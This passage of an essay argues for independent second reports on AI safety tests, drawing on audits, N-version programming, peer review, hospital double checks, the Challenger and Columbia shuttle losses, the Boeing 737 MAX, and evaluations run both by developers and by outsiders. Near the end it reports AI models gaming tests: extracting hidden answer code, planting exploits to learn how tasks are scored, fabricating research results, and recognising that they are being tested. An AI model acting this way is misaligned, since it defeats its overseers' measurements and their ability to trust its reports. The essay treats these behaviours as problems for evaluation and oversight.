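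The reforms seem to have been worth the money. They cost roughly $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though the researchers call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the gains could fade after two years, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

Most of the wrong readings in Gujarat were made up, so the experiment supports using random checks against dishonesty more than against honest mistakes. An AI developer could copy much of the design by having a contractor rerun a random fifth of its safety tests. This would be easier in one way than rechecking a factory in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions change between measurements and a frozen model doesn't.

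Paying for accuracy would be much harder in AI testing. Auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, and the researchers could reasonably treat the colleges' readings as the truth. AI scores vary with elicitation, so a company that paid one tester to match the other's score would reward copying the other's setup, including any faults.

The clustering is also worth looking for in AI. If many models' scores fell just below the thresholds in their developers' safety frameworks, outsiders would have reason to be suspicious. But each developer releases only a few models a year, so the pattern might take a long time to appear.

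### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers have used N-version programming to test whether people who work apart still make the same mistakes. Several people write the same program separately, and a computer compares the outputs. With three versions, two correct programs can outvote a faulty one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces the idea of N-version programming to 1978.

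The gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of a program written separately to the same requirements. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, they ran each version on a million automated tests, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Shared failures were common enough for Knight and Leveson to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

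Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson accuse some of these critics, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of misdescribing what they had done. Their original claim was fairly narrow. They rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently on the one problem they had set, which left open whether several versions might still be better than one.

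Others later used data from the same experiment to argue for writing several versions of a program. Hatton, for example, concluded that a developer who can afford several versions should write them, because the combination is likely to be more reliable than a single program. His argument assumes that the advantage of three voting programs over one keeps growing, though more slowly than it would if the programs failed independently. Other published data suggest that this assumption may be wrong.

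More testing can't always settle the dispute over how much a second version adds. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when programs must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that they fail independently. Failures are then so rare that nobody can run enough tests to see how often they coincide.

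AI developers have a similar problem, simply because they have few releases to learn from. On the invented figures from the theory of second reports, a company with ten releases a year would have about one faulty model a year. After 25 years, independent checkers would together have let one fault through, and correlated checkers three. A difference that small could easily be luck. A company would learn much more from planted faults.

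The programmers probably made mistakes on the same inputs because those inputs were hard for everyone. Two AI evaluators who build separate harnesses for the same hacking test could also both mishandle an awkward case, such as a model that completes the task in a way neither foresaw. But the programmers all had to follow one specification. A contractor that designs its own test doesn't have to follow the test team's specification, so its mistakes may overlap less with the team's.

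The experiment is newly relevant because AI has made programs easier to write. Shape of Code reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. If one AI model writes them all, they may well share more mistakes than the 27 programs did. The same risk would arise if an evaluator used a developer's own model to write a second harness for that developer's tests.

### How many errors a reviewer finds

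Scientific journals ask their reviewers for something close to a methodological review. To measure how well reviewers do this, Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008) sent papers with deliberate errors to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal.

Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. They did about as well on two later papers, averaging 2.71 and 3.0. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a medical trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection.

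A reviewer who finds 2.58 of nine errors misses about 71% of them. If reviewers did equally well and missed errors independently, two would find about 4.4 of the nine and three would find about 5.7. These estimates are optimistic, because some errors were easier to spot than others.

Training reviewers helped only a little. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same programme, compared reviewers who attended a workshop or used a self-taught package with reviewers who got no training. According to a summary from ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes better peer review, both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection.

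Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to find errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how complete the published reports were. An AI company shouldn't expect a short course or a checklist to turn an ordinary manager into a good second reporter.

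A deputy who reads only the test team's report is in much the same position as a journal reviewer, who has only the paper, and could easily miss most of the report's errors. A deputy with full access should be able to do better. The BMJ reviewers were particularly poor at spotting errors about a study's context, so a deputy should check especially carefully whether the tests resemble real use.

### When two panels judge the same work

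Two careful reviewers can also disagree because the decision is close. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice measured how often this happens. In 2014 its organisers took 170 of 1,678 submitted papers and had two committees judge each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the organisers split the reviewers at random but divided the senior reviewers by hand, so that both committees had the right expertise. Each paper's authors replied separately to each committee.

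The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, again with about 10% of submissions. They asked authors to keep the experiment confidential and to answer the two sets of reviewers independently. The committees had disagreed on about a quarter of the papers in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed on 23% in 2021, and that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the process had run again.

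The 2021 figures imply that each committee accepted roughly 23% of the papers. Two committees accepting that many at random would have disagreed on about 35% of the papers. The real committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

Two reports on the same AI safety test should agree more often than two reviews of the same conference paper. Conference reviewers have to judge how original and important a paper is, which is partly a matter of taste, while safety reporters usually judge whether a model crossed a threshold that the company set in advance. But when the evidence is near the threshold, two reporters may disagree without either having made a mistake. A company that always treats disagreement as a sign of incompetence or bad faith will discourage reporters from dissenting.

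The experiments measured only consistency, since no answer key showed which committee was right. Two committees could both accept a bad paper for the same bad reason. AI companies could still borrow the separate replies. If the test team answers the deputy and the contractor in separate discussions, one reporter's objection, or the team's defence against it, won't influence the other reporter. The 2014 rule for resolving disagreements, which accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, would be a poor model because the equivalent rule for AI would block a release only when both reporters objected.

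### Double checks that aren't independent

In all these experiments, the organisers made sure that the second check happened. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient gets it, but busy staff have to carry out that check themselves. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. Researchers call the check primed if the first nurse gives the answer away, and the second nurse may then just confirm what they expect to see.

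There is little good evidence that double-checking works. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues found only 13 relevant studies for their systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), and rated three of them as good. None measured harm to patients, and only three explained whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

One of the good studies was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. When the researchers planted a wrong dose, 33% of the double-checking group noticed it, compared with 9% of the single-checking group. For a wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. But the double-checking group was giving insulin and the other group a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin even when the rules don't require a double check.

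A much larger trial, on three wards for elderly patients, covered 129,234 doses. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. However, the researchers relied partly on staff to report errors. Error rates also fell on every ward during the trial, perhaps because the nurses knew they were in a study.

The clearest evidence on independence comes from a children's hospital in Sydney, where observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and described the process in detail, with a flow chart. Nurses double-checked more than 93% of the 3,563, so an audit of the paperwork would have shown high compliance. But only 36 of the checks, or 1% of the doses requiring one, were independent. Nearly all the others were primed, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second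 nurse's check.

Primed checks, in which the first nurse gives the second information that could influence the check, made no detectable difference to the error rate. Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed a required double check and 71 when they didn't. Errors included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work. Double checks took up about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

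Staff can also skip the hardest part of a check. In another children's hospital that Koyama and colleagues cover, nurses followed 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. A deputy at an AI company might similarly confirm that the figures in the report match those in the summary table, but never check the code that produced them.

A later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, attributes lapses to interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. It adds that a record of a completed check doesn't prove the check was independent. For a second report on AI tests, the company could record when the reporter first saw the test team's conclusions, as well as whether the reporter signed.

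Some differences from the hospital checks should help AI companies. Nurses at the Sydney hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and a check repeated that often easily becomes a ritual. A second report on an AI model is rare and takes much longer. But whoever writes it will probably be under more pressure to accept the first answer, because the company may already have planned the launch around it.

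A randomised trial published in March 2026 tested truly independent checks. It put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through simulations with planted errors. Each pair worked under both single checking and independent double checking. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when checking alone and 77.7% when two checked independently. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, and neither had checked less carefully because of the other, the pair should have caught almost 89%. Under the correlation formula from the theory of second reports, a correlation of about 0.5 between the nurses' misses would produce this shortfall.

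But some of that shortfall may come from shirking. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A second check did not significantly improve results for nurses with under five years' experience, but it raised the share of errors caught by experienced nurses from 63.2% to 82.5%. An AI company should therefore be careful about giving the internal second report to a junior colleague, who may also find it hard to contradict the person who ran the tests.

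Some researchers now want hospitals to stop requiring double checks. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes a hospital that stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase. That is reassuring about ordinary errors, but it can't rule out a small rise in very rare, very serious ones, and catching those is the main reason for a second report on an AI model.

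The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, agrees that there are few good studies but still recommends independent checks, provided that hospitals use them selectively (*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*). The Sydney results give this some support. When double-checking was optional, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses when they chose to do it and 37 when they didn't. They may have called for a second check when they felt unsure, which is when it would help most, although the two groups of doses may have differed in other ways.

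Letting an AI developer decide when to ask for a second check would be riskier than letting a nurse decide. A second check takes a nurse only a few minutes, so a nurse in doubt has little reason to avoid one. A developer about to launch could lose millions of dollars by asking for one, and it may be most eager to release the riskiest models.

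## Accident inquiries at NASA and Boeing

Experiments can measure how often a second check catches a planted error, but participants don't lose much by waiting for the check. Accident inquiries examine decisions where people had far more to lose by waiting. They show three ways a second report can fail: nobody makes one, someone changes it under pressure, or it never reaches the person who decides. All three happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

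### The evening before Challenger's launch

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the company's work.

Under NASA's formal reporting system, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready, and three levels of NASA management reviewed it in turn. Thiokol's certificate, signed on 9 January, did not mention the O-rings. The warning about them from Thiokol's engineers on 27 January was in effect a second report to NASA. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, traces what happened to that warning.

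That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to about −5°C overnight. They feared cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. At 5.45 pm Florida time, they phoned Marshall's managers about this. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay. He suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. But Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

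A longer call began at 8.45 pm. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous flight. More soot had blown past the seals on that flight than on any other. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the seals on a launch at 75°F. Marshall's side asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

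Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call and took about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting, using sketches and photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 pm Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

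The dispute went no further up the launch chain. Around 11.30 pm Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings, because Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level. At 5 am they told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it, but he was outside the launch chain and told nobody in it. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

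### Why Thiokol changed its advice

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. Auditors in Gujarat also told paying clients what they wanted to hear, but at Thiokol the engineers first gave an unwelcome answer openly, and their own managers then withdrew it.

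Lund explained that Marshall normally made Thiokol prove the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove they would fail. There was too little data from cold launches for either side to prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof was bound to lose. An AI developer could decide in advance to delay a release if the evidence on a serious risk is inconclusive.

The two sides may also have had different delays in mind. During the first call, Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy was thinking about how a 53°F limit would affect later launches, and said it might stop NASA from launching until April. The delay calculation gives very different results for a few hours and a few months. A second reporter who objects to a release should therefore say how long it would take to settle the question.

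The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed the agency to launch Challenger, but the flight schedule had affected the programme in less direct ways. NASA had strained to fly nine missions in 1985, had scheduled 15 for 1986 and wanted 24 a year by 1990. It held Challenger's readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. NASA could not consider the new O-ring damage on that shuttle's boosters at the review, because inspectors found it four days later.

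### The missing safety staff

Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the calls with Thiokol. The Rogers Commission heard many hours of testimony before it realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. The chief engineer at headquarters had a staff of 20 and was responsible for safety across the agency. One of the 20 spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. Marshall had cut its safety staff as the number of flights rose.

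A working safety office could have found the O-ring problem well before January 1986 by reanalysing the existing flight data. Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had O-ring damage in the type of joint that later failed. More than half had it from the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's. The Commission found that nobody had analysed the trend. Marshall's head of reliability said afterwards that the pattern "just jumps off the page", but that someone had to assemble the data first.

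NASA had also weakened the channels for reporting such a finding. A 1983 rule change removed the requirement to report flight safety problems to Aldrich's level. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports from 1984 and 1985 went to managers at that level. After especially bad damage in 1985, Marshall put a formal constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor his superior knew about the constraint or the waivers.

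### A warning that nobody recognised as a refusal

The decision-makers did hear doubts from another contractor, Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell worried that ice on the launch tower might damage the orbiter's heat-protection tiles. Its division president, Rocco Petrone, told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought a launch unsafe. At the 9 am meeting, one of his staff said that Rockwell could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this to mean a small additional risk. NASA's director of shuttle engineering said it didn't sound like the way Rockwell usually opposed a launch.

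The two inquiries disagreed about who was at fault. The Rogers Commission called Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous but also criticised NASA's response. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that Rockwell had properly conveyed that it couldn't predict what the ice would do. The Committee blamed NASA for not enforcing its own requirement for definite statements of readiness. The ice did not cause the accident, but the Committee reported that it travelled far enough to hit the shuttle, contrary to the pre-launch analysis.

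Both readings support ending each second report with a plain recommendation to release or to wait. A list of uncertainties leaves too much for the reader to interpret, especially a reader who hopes to launch.

### Whether better communication would have saved Challenger

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched that day if the decision-makers had known all the facts. The House Committee on Science and Technology was less convinced that poor communication was the underlying problem. Every level of shuttle management had received information about the flawed joint over several years, including in a detailed briefing at headquarters. Nobody proposed grounding the fleet, and NASA kept flying while it worked through a 27-month repair programme. The Committee blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors.

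These views can be reconciled. Aldrich might well have stopped this launch if he had heard that Thiokol's engineers opposed it. But the joint would still have been faulty, and people who had already accepted the damage might have launched on another cold day.

The Committee also reports that NASA had never adequately tested the booster for the conditions in which it was supposed to work. More reporting would not have fixed this. Panels of experts from Thiokol, NASA and independent outside groups reviewed the booster programme many times, and the gaps in testing persisted. This looks like the correlated failure described in the theory of second reports, though the panels may simply not have examined the tests closely.

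### Columbia and the case for a separate authority

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, 17 years later. During its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers cancelled the request. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the failure of NASA's organisational system contributed to the loss of both shuttles. Columbia's engineers, like Lund, had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

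This time safety staff attended the meetings but said little, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that their silence undermined oversight. They depended on the shuttle programme for money and couldn't carry out their own detailed analyses, so cost and schedule could influence them without anyone intending it. The programme was also working towards a fixed date, 19 February 2004, for launching a section of the space station, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to it.

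The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main remedy was an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, gave the reason, as Warwick reported for Flightglobal: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board wanted a detailed plan for the authority, and for a separate independent safety programme, before shuttles flew again.

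The proposal goes further than a second report because the authority could refuse a waiver, not just criticise it. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint on his own boosters. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to let someone with no stake in the launch date decide on any exception to the safety framework.

The board took much of its inspiration from the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had never had a reactor accident. The programme stations its own representatives at contractors' sites and shipyards. They report directly to its headquarters, so a contractor's manager can't stop bad news from getting there. The programme's leaders also ask for minority opinions. If nobody disagrees, managers have to examine the proposal critically themselves. Reinartz, by contrast, took silence on a conference call as agreement.

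The board also looked at SUBSAFE, a separate programme that the Navy created after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. SUBSAFE rarely grants waivers, and a separate organisation checks that project managers comply. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan (2003), who was responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, told Congress that NASA and the Navy had spent the past year comparing their methods.

The Navy comparison is suggestive, but it can't show that separate reporting lines prevented accidents. The Navy operates many reactors for years at a time and can learn from routine use, while each shuttle flight was closer to an experiment. According to the Naval Reactors Historical Association, five people from the Navy's programme also served on the board's analysis and support team, so the people who helped the board were not all outsiders to the programme.

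### Boeing employees who checked for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated to Boeing employees much of the job of checking whether designs met its rules. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these employees and they reported to its engineers. By the time of the MAX, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers. They were supposed to provide an internal second report, but Boeing controlled their pay and careers.

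In September 2020, the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the regulator. In 2013, Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed.

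The committee's staff linked these choices to competition with Airbus, which had started selling a more efficient rival before Boeing launched the MAX. Boeing's managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees who represented the FAA said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey shows that the problem went beyond a few individuals, though not that pressure caused any particular omission.

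The transportation department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew Boeing had extended MCAS to low-speed flight, but key certification engineers at the agency did not. In a 2021 report, the inspector general concluded that the FAA's arrangements did not ensure that the employees checking on its behalf were independent enough.

After the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready. As with the shuttle's O-rings, the decision-makers knew about the risk but judged that they had time to fix it.

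Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and give them advisers from its own staff, so they can reach the agency without going through their managers. The law prohibits companies from interfering with these employees' work and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA also cannot delegate decisions on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

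The law kept delegation, so Boeing still pays the people who check its designs. An expert panel that the law created reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised these checkers' reporting lines, but that managers could still retaliate against them through their salaries and layoff rankings.

### What inquiries into disasters leave out

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules, rather than knowingly ignoring the risks to save time. Each time O-rings came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, decided that it was within a safe margin and flew again. Damage that had once surprised them came to seem normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

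The Rogers Commission's evidence fits this account quite well. Marshall didn't class O-ring erosion as an anomaly in the reports it sent upwards, so NASA's tracking system never flagged it. Vaughan thought the schedule mattered mainly because it shaped what people saw as an acceptable risk. If she is right, removing the deadline on the night before a launch would help less than bringing in someone who hadn't accepted the earlier damage. That is a good argument for an outside reporter, although the outside groups that reviewed the boosters did not prevent the accident.

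The Columbia inquiry found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes in much the same way. This finding is not independent support for Vaughan's theory, because the board had taken her testimony, and a NASA history volume (2006) says that the board's broader view of the causes was partly due to her urging.

A larger problem is that governments seldom hold inquiries unless there has been a disaster. Shuttles had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last flight, several times with damaged O-rings. No comparable inquiry counted how often engineers had objected before a safe flight, or how often managers had overruled them and been right. Without those figures, nobody can say how much an ignored objection raises the chance of an accident.

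Hindsight also affects the witnesses. Challenger's launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. He probably meant it, but he was speaking after seven people had died, and few officials in his position would have said anything else. If he had been told the night before the launch, he would have heard an engineer's worry without firm numbers, together with Marshall's confident reply.

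NASA's launch of the shuttle Discovery in July 2006 is a rare documented case of safety objections being overruled without an accident following. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the flight because foam might still come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and openly overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two men chose not to appeal. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't show that Griffin was right about the odds, just as earlier safe flights didn't show that the O-rings were sound. AI developers could start to build a record of such cases by logging every objection raised before a release, including those that turn out not to matter.

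## AI tests run twice, by the developer and by outsiders

AI tests produce figures, whereas accident inquiries have to piece a decision together from memories and memos. When a developer and an outsider test the same model, people can therefore compare the results directly, and they often differ a lot. Most of the cases with clear figures concern general ability rather than safety, but testers measure dangerous abilities in much the same way and run into the same problems.

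Few AI tests have been run by both the developer and outsiders, partly because outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation. METR lists 15 reports on models it has evaluated since 2023, and developers cooperated in 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

### When the company tests a stronger version

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company said o3 could solve just over a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. The next-best model had solved about 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, tested o3 itself when OpenAI released the model in April 2025. The released model scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

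According to BusinessGhana, the 25% came from a version that used more computing power than the one OpenAI released. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said at the announcement that o3 reached that score in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it did far more work on each problem. The problems probably differed too. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) explains that Epoch AI normally reports results on 290 private problems, in a version dated February 2025, two months after OpenAI's announcement. Since the model, the amount of computing and probably the problems all changed, the two scores can't show how much each change mattered.

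OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says the company commissioned its 300 core problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI saw many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3 but agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch AI kept a separate set private. The gap between 25% and 10% has ordinary explanations, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but nobody outside the company could have ruled out a breach from the 25% score alone.

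If o3's gap had appeared in a test for dangerous abilities, the company would have overestimated the danger of the model it released. Underestimating the danger is worse, and this can happen when a company tests an early checkpoint and then improves the model before launch.

FrontierMath has since become too easy for the best models. QbitAI reported in September 2026 (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

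### The same model with different software

GPT-6 Astra also got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, simple software that is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed.

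Those two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. With the reasoning setting held constant, the choice of harness therefore changes the score by 36 to 45 percentage points. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness.

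OpenAI had already found the reason while investigating why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on these games. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, with less and less of the early evidence. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

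ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter to see how well a model does with its maker's own tools. The adapter result is usually more important for a safety decision, since people who misuse a model can use the product's best features.

OpenAI looked into Sol's low score because it wanted a higher one. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities makes it easier to release the model, so nobody at the company has the same reason to look for a fault in the harness. An outsider with an equally basic harness could get the same low score and appear to confirm it. OpenAI reduced this risk in METR's tests of Sol by giving METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own coding software.

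Readers easily lose track of these conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

### How to score a model that cheats

Testers can disagree about a model even when they have the same records of what it did. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. All three came from the same runs, but the lowest was about 11 hours and the highest was over 270 hours.

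The estimates differ because Sol often cheated. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal how the tasks would be scored.

METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far outside the range its tasks can measure. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the confidence interval then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

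Marking cheating as failure can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that cheated might also have managed the task honestly. For example, when Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its improved checks found 11 cases in which the model had reached answers to BrowseComp, a web research test, in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly. The proportion could be much lower on METR's longest tasks, but rerunning them without the loophole would be better than guessing. Cheating can also be evidence of a dangerous ability, since a model that breaks into a scoring system has shown some skill at hacking.

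OpenAI also noticed the cheating. According to R&D World, its system card mentions the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". The developer and the outside tester agreed about how the model behaved, even though the tester couldn't settle on a number.

METR and OpenAI also agreed about the risk, but this agreement is less independent. METR judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because its own measurement was unreliable, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. If those scores were too low, both METR and OpenAI could be wrong.

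Even without cheating, these measurements are imprecise. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its limit lay. A second tester who got 20 hours would not have contradicted METR's estimate.

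### Safeguards on or off

When one side tests the finished product and the other tests a version without safeguards, both may be right about different things.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the testing, and they published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions on one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more false answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, and that o3 did much better.

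The exchange shows that rivals can test each other's models and publish unflattering results about their own. Each company used its own tests, so few of their figures can be compared. Outsiders also learn little from the exchange about how the products behave with every safeguard on. Neither company could examine how the other trained its models or used them internally. Each company also knows best how to get good results from its own models, so some of the differences may reflect the testers' experience.

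Since then developers have sometimes given evaluators both kinds of access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning. Developers also vary the safeguards in their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran that test without the extra safeguards it uses in the product, so an outsider testing the product might well find more refusals. To measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training. Anyone comparing a second report with these results would need to know which version each figure comes from.

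### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had this problem when testing whether Anthropic's models would sabotage AI safety research.

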